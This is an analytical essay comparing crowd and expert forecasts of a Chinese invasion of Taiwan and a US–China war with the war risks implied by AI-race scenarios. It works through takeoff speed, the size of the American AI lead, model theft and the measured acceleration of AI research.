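*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes two prices from Manifold, where traders bet play money: a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. The post gives Xi Jinping's age as 72, so the prices date from between June 2025 and June 2026. The 15-point difference is the chance that China first invades in 2028 or 2029. The first price implies a 78% chance of no invasion by the end of 2027. If China has not invaded by then, the risk for 2028–2029 is therefore 0.15 / 0.78, or about 19%, which is about 10% a year.

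*Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger's Effective Altruism Forum essay on preventing an invasion, also gives a figure of 37%. About 800 forecasters gave this as the chance of an invasion within ten years. It is equivalent to 4.5% a year, less than half of Manifold's rate. McGuire, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions, thinks 37% is a little high and puts the ten-year chance at 25%.

| Forecast | Period | Chance | Yearly rate |
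|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL) | November 2025 to the end of 2034 | 15% | 1.8% |
| Full-scale invasion (casens) | November 2025 to the end of 2027 | 10% | 5% |
| Full-scale blockade (Metaculus) | November 2025 to the end of 2029 | 40% | 12% |
| Invasion (Manifold) | 2028 and 2029, if none before | 19% | 10% |
| Invasion (crowd quoted by McGuire and Ottinger) | Ten years | 37% | 4.5% |

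The forecast probability of an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was 10% on Metaculus and 22% on Manifold. These figures need no conversion because they share an end date, yet they differ by about a factor of two. A difference of that size between an AI scenario and a baseline therefore doesn't mean much.

Forecasts for very short periods give much lower chances. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) gave a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the six months from November 25, 2025. That is about 2% a year, for a broader event than any in the table. The short-term and longer-term forecasts can be consistent, because an invasion would take months to prepare. Forecasters who see no preparations can be confident about the next six months and still worry about 2029.

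The risk is therefore unlikely to be the same every year, and recent news supports this. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report from October 1, American officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely. Xi had told his forces to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign has delayed them and left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs the military. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. The officials expect the risk to grow if Taiwan's ruling party wins a fourth term.

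How this changes the Manifold figures depends on whether the risk has disappeared or only moved to later years, a difference that a constant annual rate would hide. Suppose a forecaster now gives an invasion before 2028 a 3% chance. If the risk for 2028–2029 stays at 19%, the total before 2030 falls from 37% to about 21%. If China is only waiting, the total might still be 37%, but the risk for 2028–2029 would have to be 35%, or nearly 20% a year.

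Crowd forecasts for different periods aren't always consistent either. In November 2025, Metaculus showed a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035 and the same chance before 2050. Taken together, the two figures would mean there was no risk of a war starting between 2035 and 2050. Only 60 people had answered the 2050 question, and they were probably not the same group that answered the 2035 question.

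### From an invasion to a US–China war

China could invade Taiwan without fighting the United States, so the chance of a US–China war over Taiwan is the chance of an invasion multiplied by the chance that the United States fights if China invades. In 2024, 1,260 forecasters on the Metaculus question *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) put the chance of the United States fighting at 65%, with a middle range of 50% to 75%. McGuire and Ottinger quote a later figure of 62%. In an older article, UnHerd reported a median of 83% from a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

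McGuire's own estimate is 50%. He thinks the second Trump administration is much less willing than its predecessors to fight for other countries. But China might leave it no choice by attacking American forces first, to gain time before the United States and its allies could mobilize.

The crowd's figures imply about a 23% chance (0.37 × 0.62) of a US–China war within ten years that begins with an invasion of Taiwan. McGuire's own figures imply 12.5% (0.25 × 0.5). The crowd's 23% is higher than the direct forecast of 15%, but it should be lower, because the direct forecast also covers wars that start without an invasion. Of the experts polled by Lin and colleagues, 43% named the South China Sea as the most likely place for Chinese military escalation in 2026, and 33% named the Taiwan Strait.

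Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In Metaculus' *US Response If China Invades Taiwan 2035*, a single physical attack by the United States on Chinese ships, personnel, infrastructure or civilians within a year counts as a response with military force. The attack must be in direct retaliation and ordered by the president or a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A covert assassination counts, but a cyberattack doesn't. Some forecasters may expect such a response but not anything they would call a war. The rest of the gap probably comes from different people answering at different times.

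The two factors also affect each other. About 68% of the experts surveyed by Lin and colleagues thought China saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan's defense than a year earlier. If China expects the United States to stay out, an invasion becomes more likely but a US–China war after an invasion becomes less likely. If the chance of American intervention fell from 62% to 40% and the chance of an invasion rose from 37% to 55%, their product would be 22%, almost the same as before. A forecaster who updated only one factor would get the direction of the change wrong or exaggerate it.

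McGuire also estimates a 5% chance that a US–China war over Taiwan would go nuclear. Multiplying this by the crowd's 37% for an invasion and his own 50% gives about a 0.9% chance of nuclear war. Using his own 25% for an invasion instead gives 0.6%. On Metaculus, 28 forecasters put the chance of a nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan at 1% before 2030 and 1.5% before 2035. If the chance of a US–China war is 15%, the 1.5% figure implies about a 10% chance that such a war would go nuclear, twice McGuire's estimate.

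### Which figures can be compared

The table sets the main AI documents beside the baselines. "Inferred" means that the author does not give the figure.

| Source | Event | Horizon | Condition | Stated or inferred | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Major war during the AI race, from any cause | To about 2030 | None, but it expects AGI by about 2027 | Inferred from wording | 10% to 50% |
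| Katzke and Futerman | Great-power war | No date | A race to a decisive superintelligence | Stated in words | "Significant risk" |
| *AI 2027* | US–China war | Until the race ends | A race to superintelligence | Inferred from the story | 5% to over 50% |
| AI Futures Project games | World war | April 2027 to the end of the game | A close race and stolen weights | Inferred from "a few" | About 10% of games |
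| Delaney | Effective Chinese attacks and no American retreat | No date | The United States nears superintelligence alone | Inferred by multiplying | 17% |
| Burdette and Demelash | Preventive war over AGI | No date | Rapid progress continues | Stated in words | "Low" |
| Alexander | Nuclear war that destroys humanity | 30 years | A pause that lasts | Stated | 5% |
| MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | US–China war | Before 2035 | None | Stated | 15% |
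| casens | Full-scale invasion of Taiwan | Before 2028 | None | Stated | 10% |
| Manifold | Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2030 | None | Stated | 37% |
| McGuire and Ottinger | Invasion that the United States fights | Ten years | None | Inferred from the crowd's figures | 23% |
| Aylward and colleagues | Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force | Ten years | None | Share of experts | 70% agree |
| Lin and colleagues | US–China conflict over Taiwan | Three years | None | Share of experts | 41% see a higher risk |

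Among the AI documents, *Situational Awareness* is the most comparable to the forecast of a US–China war, because Aschenbrenner's unlucky case includes wars unrelated to AI. His essay appeared in June 2024, so it is fairer to compare it with the 9% that Metaculus showed that December than with the later 15%. If the annual risk is constant, 9% before 2035 implies about 5% by the end of 2029. Aschenbrenner's range runs from twice to ten times that figure. Even the mildest plausible reading of his words gives 5%, about the same as the Metaculus forecast.

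Burdette and Demelash call the chance of a preventive war over AGI "low." That is compatible with the crowd's 15%, which covers war from any cause. Someone could accept the 15% and still give a preventive war over AGI a 2% chance.

Delaney's 17% cannot be compared directly with the crowd's 15%, because it has no date and is not a probability of war. Both the 17% and the games' 10% also assume a particular starting position, so a reader would have to multiply each by the chance that the world reaches that position before comparing it with a baseline.

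Alexander's 5% is far more pessimistic than the Metaculus forecast of 1.5% for a nuclear conflict before 2035, even though both work out to 0.17% a year. His estimate covers more countries, but it requires the destruction of humanity, whereas a single nuclear weapon used over Taiwan would probably satisfy the Metaculus question.

The experts' 70% can be compared with the 65% and 50% from earlier years of the same survey, but not with any of the probabilities. The increase shows that worry about Taiwan has grown among the kind of people who answer the survey.

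### Wars that start for other reasons

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes AI forecasts for mostly treating a conflict with China as a conflict about AI. Its examples are *AI 2027*, where China is motivated by chips, and *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, where it is motivated by American sabotage. The post adds that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts of AI progress, which are supposed to account for everything, don't mention the possibility of a war.

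*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a model of AI progress can leave out outside shocks. It asks only that forecasters say so and estimate how likely the shocks are. Alexander did the first by making his AGI dates conditional on no catastrophe, but he gave no probability for that condition.

Adding a war over Taiwan to a scenario would change its forecast of AI progress as well as the total risk. By one estimate the post cites, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, so AI progress would slow everywhere. The effect on the US lead over China is less clear. In a discussion of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, which imagines the wars in Ukraine and Iran merging with one over Taiwan, a commenter wants the computing forecasts behind *AI 2027* revised. If the United States lost its supply of Taiwanese chips and the two countries ended up level,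 neither would have a lead that gave it time to work on safety. The first post suggests the United States might keep much of its advantage, since China also relies on Taiwanese chips and American companies would stop selling to it.

The fighting could also alert leaders to AGI. Governments already at war would be less reluctant to bomb chip factories and data centers or kill researchers. A war that began for reasons unrelated to AI could then turn into the kind the scenarios describe.

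The usual objection is that if AGI is near, there is little time for an unrelated war to come first. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* concedes this in a footnote and advises readers who are confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030 to give its argument less weight. The argument is meant for people who expect takeoff in the 2030s. An earlier version said that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected takeoff in that decade, and Kokotajlo objected in the comments.

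At the Metaculus rate of 1.8% a year, the chance of a US–China war is about 4% over the two years to the end of 2028 and about 13% over the eight years to the end of 2034. At 5% a year, the chance of an invasion is about 10% over the same two years and 34% over the eight. Short timelines therefore remove most of the omitted risk, but someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, as Aschenbrenner now does, still faces a chance of war of a few percent by then.

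The timing of the danger weakens the reply further. When many people expected takeoff in 2027, they could reasonably ignore Taiwan, and the American officials' assessment suggests they would have been right to do so that year. But the officials see the risk rising from 2028, so AGI forecasts that have moved back a year or two now fall in the more dangerous period.

### Adding the two risks without counting wars twice

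Let a be the chance of a US–China war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. Let b be the chance of a war caused by AI if no other war has come first. The chance of either is

a + (1 − a) × b

If a is 12% and b is 10%, the total is about 21%. Adding them gives 22%, so correcting for overlap makes little difference when both risks are small. Mistakes about what a and b include matter much more.

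The Metaculus 15% cannot serve as a, because its forecasters did not have to assume that AGI is far away, and a war over AI would settle the question as "Yes" too. Many people who make such forecasts expect both developments in the same period. In the survey by Aylward and colleagues, 58% thought AGI would exist by 2036. If the Metaculus forecasters attributed 3 percentage points to a war over AI, a should be 12%. Nobody knows the real number, but adding a separate AI risk to the full 15% counts that part twice.

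Adding a Taiwan forecast to Aschenbrenner's range would count some wars twice, because the range already includes ordinary wars. The same could happen with Delaney's figure, which may include attacks made during an ordinary war. The value of b also has to include the chance that the dangerous race takes place at all. For example, if the chance of a race is 40% and the chance of war during it is 25%, b is 10%.

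Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war. Some wars would then have both causes and couldn't be sorted neatly into AI wars and Taiwan wars. It is easier to compare the risk of war with and without the race. Suppose China invades with 30% probability in either case, and the race raises the chance that the United States fights from 50% to 65%, because Taiwan's chips have become more valuable. The race then adds 4.5 percentage points to the risk of a US–China war over Taiwan, raising it from 15% to 19.5%.

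Forecasting sites could measure this difference more directly with paired questions. For example, Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* shows a 10% chance of an invasion if China gives up the option of using force and a 41% chance if it doesn't, according to 19 forecasters. A similar pair could cover war with and without AGI by 2030.

The answers would still not show cause and effect on their own. If China gave up force, it would probably have lost interest in invading already, so the promise itself would not explain the whole 31-point gap. War could also affect whether AGI arrives. A war over Taiwan in 2028 would cut off the supply of chips and make AGI by 2030 less likely, so worlds in which AGI arrived by then would tend to be those that had stayed peaceful. Forecasters could then correctly report a lower chance of war with AGI than without it, even if AGI made war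 more likely.

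## How takeoff speed and the size of the lead change the estimate

Most of the wars in the AI documents have causes other than Taiwan, and how likely they look depends largely on two assumptions: how quickly AI improves once it does its own research, and how far ahead the United States is when that begins. A war over Taiwan could start regardless of what happens in AI.

### From a short lead to a war

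Most of the scenarios and strategy papers describe the same chain of events. A lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability because AI now does the research. The gap gives the leading country military dominance. The rival realizes what is happening while it can still stop the project. This chain leads to war only if every step occurs, the rival then chooses to attack, and the attack escalates.

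Skeptics question different steps in the argument. Mazarr expects progress to be too gradual for a large gap to open. Fearon doubts that any gap would let one nuclear power safely attack another. Arnold doubts that either government can see how far the other has progressed, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project.

The estimate depends heavily on which steps an author takes for granted. In an invented example, a reader might see a 60% chance that a large gap opens, a 40% chance that the gap brings dominance, and a 50% chance that China realizes this in time. The reader might also see a 70% chance that China could still do something about it, and a 25% chance that war would follow if it could. The chance of war is then about 2% (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.25). Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence is decisive and that governments are well informed,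 which amounts to setting the first three chances at 100%. The same reader would then get about 18% (0.7 × 0.25).

The figures also depend on each other. A faster takeoff makes a large gap more likely, but China is then less likely to react in time.

### What a three-month lead is worth

The authors of *AI 2027* estimate how many times faster research on algorithms goes with AI than with people alone. Their multiplier is 4 once AI can replace the best programmers, 25 once it can replace the best AI researchers, and 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher. A lead of L months at a multiplier of m is worth

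L × m

months of progress at the ordinary human pace. A three-month lead is therefore worth one year at 4×, about six years at 25× and about 62 years at 250×.

The 62-year figure holds only if the multiplier stays at 250 for all three months. If it instead climbed from 25 to 250 over that time at a steady percentage rate, it would average about 98, and the lead would amount to 24 years.

The multiplier covers algorithms, so these years measure a lead in AI software, not military technology. The leading country would be running far more advanced software on today's chips, but it would still have to design, build and test its weapons. In the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as a comparison, the coalition had already built its better equipment and trained with it. For some months, the period Aschenbrenner fears most, a country could be decades ahead in AI software while its armed forces were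 little stronger than before.

US dominance might also harm China less than it fears. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a country get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so while losing almost nothing. A United States with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from US growth and might still put American cities at risk. But Chinese leaders could not count on that restraint.

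### Theft, imitation and computing power

The same calculation shows what happens to the gap if China copies American work or has fewer chips.

| China's position | Gap at 4× | Gap at 25× | Gap at 250× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months behind | 1 year | 6 years | 62 years |
| One month behind, through imitation | 4 months | 2 years | 21 years |
| Two weeks behind, through theft | 2 months | 1 year | 10 years |
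| Level after a theft, then three months with a fifth of the computing power | 10 months | 5 years | 50 years |

After stealing a model, China would still trail the US by the model's age plus the time it takes to get the copy running. If that totals two weeks, one theft nearly closes the gap when AI progress runs at 4× the ordinary pace. At 250×, the same two weeks leave a gap of about ten years of ordinary progress, so China would have to keep stealing models.

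Chinese companies can also study published research and imitate the American models that anyone can use, but they can't easily imitate a model that an American company keeps for its own researchers. If American companies stop releasing their best work, imitation may become harder just as the multiplier rises.

The last row of the table uses a simple model from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, treats researchers' labor and the computing power for experiments as equally important, so that the speed of research on algorithms is proportional to

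√(labor × computing power for experiments)

Once AI does the research, a country with a fifth of the chips can run a fifth as many AI researchers and a fifth as many experiments, so it works at a fifth of the speed. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If the two started level and OpenBrain's research ran 25 times as fast as it would without AI, OpenBrain would make 75 months of progress in the next three months and DeepCent would make 15, a gap of five years.

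Five years is probably too high. The calculation leaves out further theft, and it doesn't account for each new discovery taking more work than the last, which slows the leader more than the follower. But it supports Delaney's warning that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models.

Delaney notes that if China can keep stealing models well into an intelligence explosion, the United States may never gain a large lead, and China would then have no need to attack. American companies can prevent the theft only with much stronger security. Katzke and Futerman argue that extreme security would probably mean concentrating the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage. Protecting the lead could therefore give China more reason to attack and make an attack more likely to succeed.

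### Why a middle speed may be the most dangerous

According to Delaney, the United States may take China by surprise if takeoff is too fast, and may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow. A takeoff that lasts months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a slow takeoff is unlikely to give one country a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, other countries could run their own projects and roughly keep up, much as they did during the Industrial Revolution. One country could in theory pull ahead slowly, but its rivals would see this coming long in advance and could interfere, and the benefits of its work would spread across borders.

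The table puts invented figures on the tradeoff.

| Length of takeoff | Chance of a decisive advantage | Chance that China notices and can act in time | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| One year | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Ten years | 5% | 95% | 5% |

If a third of the cases in the last column ended in war, the risk would be about 3% for the one-month takeoff, 10% for the one-year takeoff and 2% for the ten-year takeoff.

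This peak depends on China being unprepared for a fast takeoff. If China had already planned its attack, placed malware in American data centers and agreed on a signal to act, its chance of acting in time during a one-month takeoff might be 50% instead of 10%. The chance of both would rise to 40%, and the fastest takeoff would be the most dangerous. MAIM's recommendations include this kind of advance planning. A government that expected a fast takeoff might also attack before it began, although Delaney points out that spies can report on a rival's technology much more easily than they can predict its effects.

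A ten-year takeoff looks safest in the table because the table leaves out every other cause of war. If those causes created a 1.5% risk of a US–China war each year, the risk over the ten years would be about 14%.

A one-month takeoff could be dangerous even if it left China no time to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that people are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves extremely fast, because methods of control may stop working and researchers would have almost no time to develop new ones.

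### Large leads and close races

Aschenbrenner thinks a "healthy lead" makes the race safer, while Katzke and Futerman list a rival's hope of winning as one of three conditions that might keep it peaceful. These claims seem to conflict, but all three writers measure the race in months, and how much a month matters changes during takeoff.

Suppose a lead worth ten years of ordinary progress gives a decisive advantage. If progress runs at 4 times the ordinary pace, the leader needs to be two and a half years ahead. At 25 times it needs to be just under five months ahead, and at 250 times about two weeks. A three-month lead is therefore decisive at 250 times the ordinary pace but leaves the race close at 4 times.

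A close race can keep the peace only while both governments think they might win. If the multiplier rose from 4 to 250 within a year, the Chinese government could go from content to desperate within months. At a multiplier of 4, a two-year lead would be worth eight years of ordinary progress, so China would know much earlier that it was losing. It would have longer to prepare an attack, but the United States would also have longer to protect its data centers and offer China a deal.

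A large lead is safer only if the United States uses the extra time well. Rendall and colleagues doubt it would. They point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would care about safety, but the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims.

Delaney thinks that crossing some threshold a week before China would not give the United States supremacy. He thinks only the size of the gap matters, so China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good. This is a better reason for calm in a close race than the hope of winning, because a government that needs to win may panic when it falls behind, while one that only needs to stay close can accept second place indefinitely. But at a pace of 250×, "nearly as good" means a few days behind, and China would have to keep up with fewer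 chips.

A close race might also tempt the leader to attack. Burdette and Demelash worry most about a country that already has AGI and sees its rival about to catch up, and a short lead brings that moment sooner. Neither a long nor a short lead is safe in itself, because a shorter lead gives China less reason to attack but the United States more.

### The American lead in late 2026

Analysts usually estimate the American lead by comparing the best American models, which are closed, with the best Chinese models that anyone can download. No published figure measures the lead directly.

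*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the public could first use a closed model with the same score as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest downloadable model. This lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days on December 3. It grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. By the same method, the DeepSeek model that caused alarm in January 2025 was 130 days behind at its release.

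Other measures show a longer lag, especially for hacking, which matters most for sabotage.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall score, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber capabilities, recent Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
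| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The October figure is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and comes from *Open-weight models*, a page on which the research group Epoch AI tracks the gap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the cyber lag had narrowed after standing at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The last two rows of the table come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the fairer comparison, and the three-month figure may understate the Chinese models' lag.

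The lag of downloadable models is an imperfect measure of China's lag. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind in December, almost twice as far as Kimi. That suggests part of the lag comes from the kind of company that gives its models away rather than from its country. The comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models.

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models' 4.4-month lag behind closed ones means that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long. Either ratio could matter a great deal commercially, but neither is comparable to the gap between the two armies in the Gulf War.

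Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. The lead that matters for takeoff is the one between the models that each side uses for its own research. It equals

public lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If American companies use a new model internally for three months before they release it, and Chinese companies do so for one month, a public lag of three months means a real lead of five months. If Chinese companies held their models back longer than American companies did, the real lead would be smaller than the public lag. *AI 2027* predicts that secrecy will increase as AI takes over research, which would make the public lag a less reliable guide to the real lead just as that lead became more important.

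### The pace of AI research

In November 2026, METR published the best evidence so far on how much AI is speeding up its own development. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

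The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the tests. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Other data also clearly show some acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of it in three of four measures.

METR's figure of 2 needs converting before it can be used in the lead calculation, because it describes AI progress as a whole, while the multipliers in *AI 2027* describe research on algorithms. Cotra converts it to a research speedup of perhaps two to three, which is the figure to compare with the 4 in *AI 2027*. Research must have sped up more than overall progress because progress also depends on computing power, which has not sped up. Labor is only one part of that research, so AI must be multiplying the researchers' labor by even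 more, maybe by ten. Anthropic's staff informally put that labor multiplier at about 12.

| Lead | Worth at 2× | Worth at 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka's public lag) | 6 months | 9 months |
| 5 months (the invented internal lead) | 10 months | 15 months |
| 6.5 months (Epoch AI's cyber lag) | 13 months | 20 months |

At this pace, a ten-year advantage would require a lead of 40 to 60 months. The American lead in late 2026 is nowhere near decisive by this standard, even if the internal gap is twice the public one.

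That could change quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts current progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also explains that progress could slow because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and good ideas become harder to find, so AI has to multiply their labor by more and more just to maintain the new pace. If the multiplier nevertheless reached 25 in 2027, today's three-month lag would amount to about six years of progress.

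### What Chinese leaders believe

Chinese officials can learn from the news that AI research is speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding of an acceleration at Anthropic on the day it came out. But officials would learn much less about the reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, because it could help other developers. Chinese officials can therefore see the acceleration more easily than they can judge how long it will last.

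China may not believe that the winner of a race to superintelligence would dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". At least in public, it neither talks nor acts as though it were trying to get there before the United States. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They suggest that some of those people probably believe the story and that others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the tech industry.

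The behavior of Chinese companies supports this reading. A government that expected the best AI to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its companies publish their strongest models for anyone to download, including Americans. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download in November 2026. The evidence is not conclusive, because open release also wins customers and the government could stop it at any time.

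Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more skeptical than influential Americans that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. China may therefore put its effort into other designs and be caught by surprise if the skeptics are wrong. China's official warnings about AI in 2026, including the one in *Qiushi*, were mostly about dangers other than an American victory.

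All of this evidence is indirect. Most of it is public statements, which leaders can use to hide their plans, and interpretations by foreign researchers. It suggests that a Chinese attack to stop an American superintelligence is unlikely for now, because China's leaders don't seem to hold the belief that would motivate one.

American behavior could change that belief. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the United States insists that a race is under way. US signals currently conflict, since the Trump administration talks about winning but has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

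The situation could be more dangerous if Chinese leaders start taking the race seriously late rather than early. If they did so at today's pace, they would be less than two years behind by most of these measures and would have time to build, bargain or steal. If they became convinced only once the multiplier had reached 25, the same three-month lead would equal about six years of progress at today's pace, and they might have only a few months to decide what to do.
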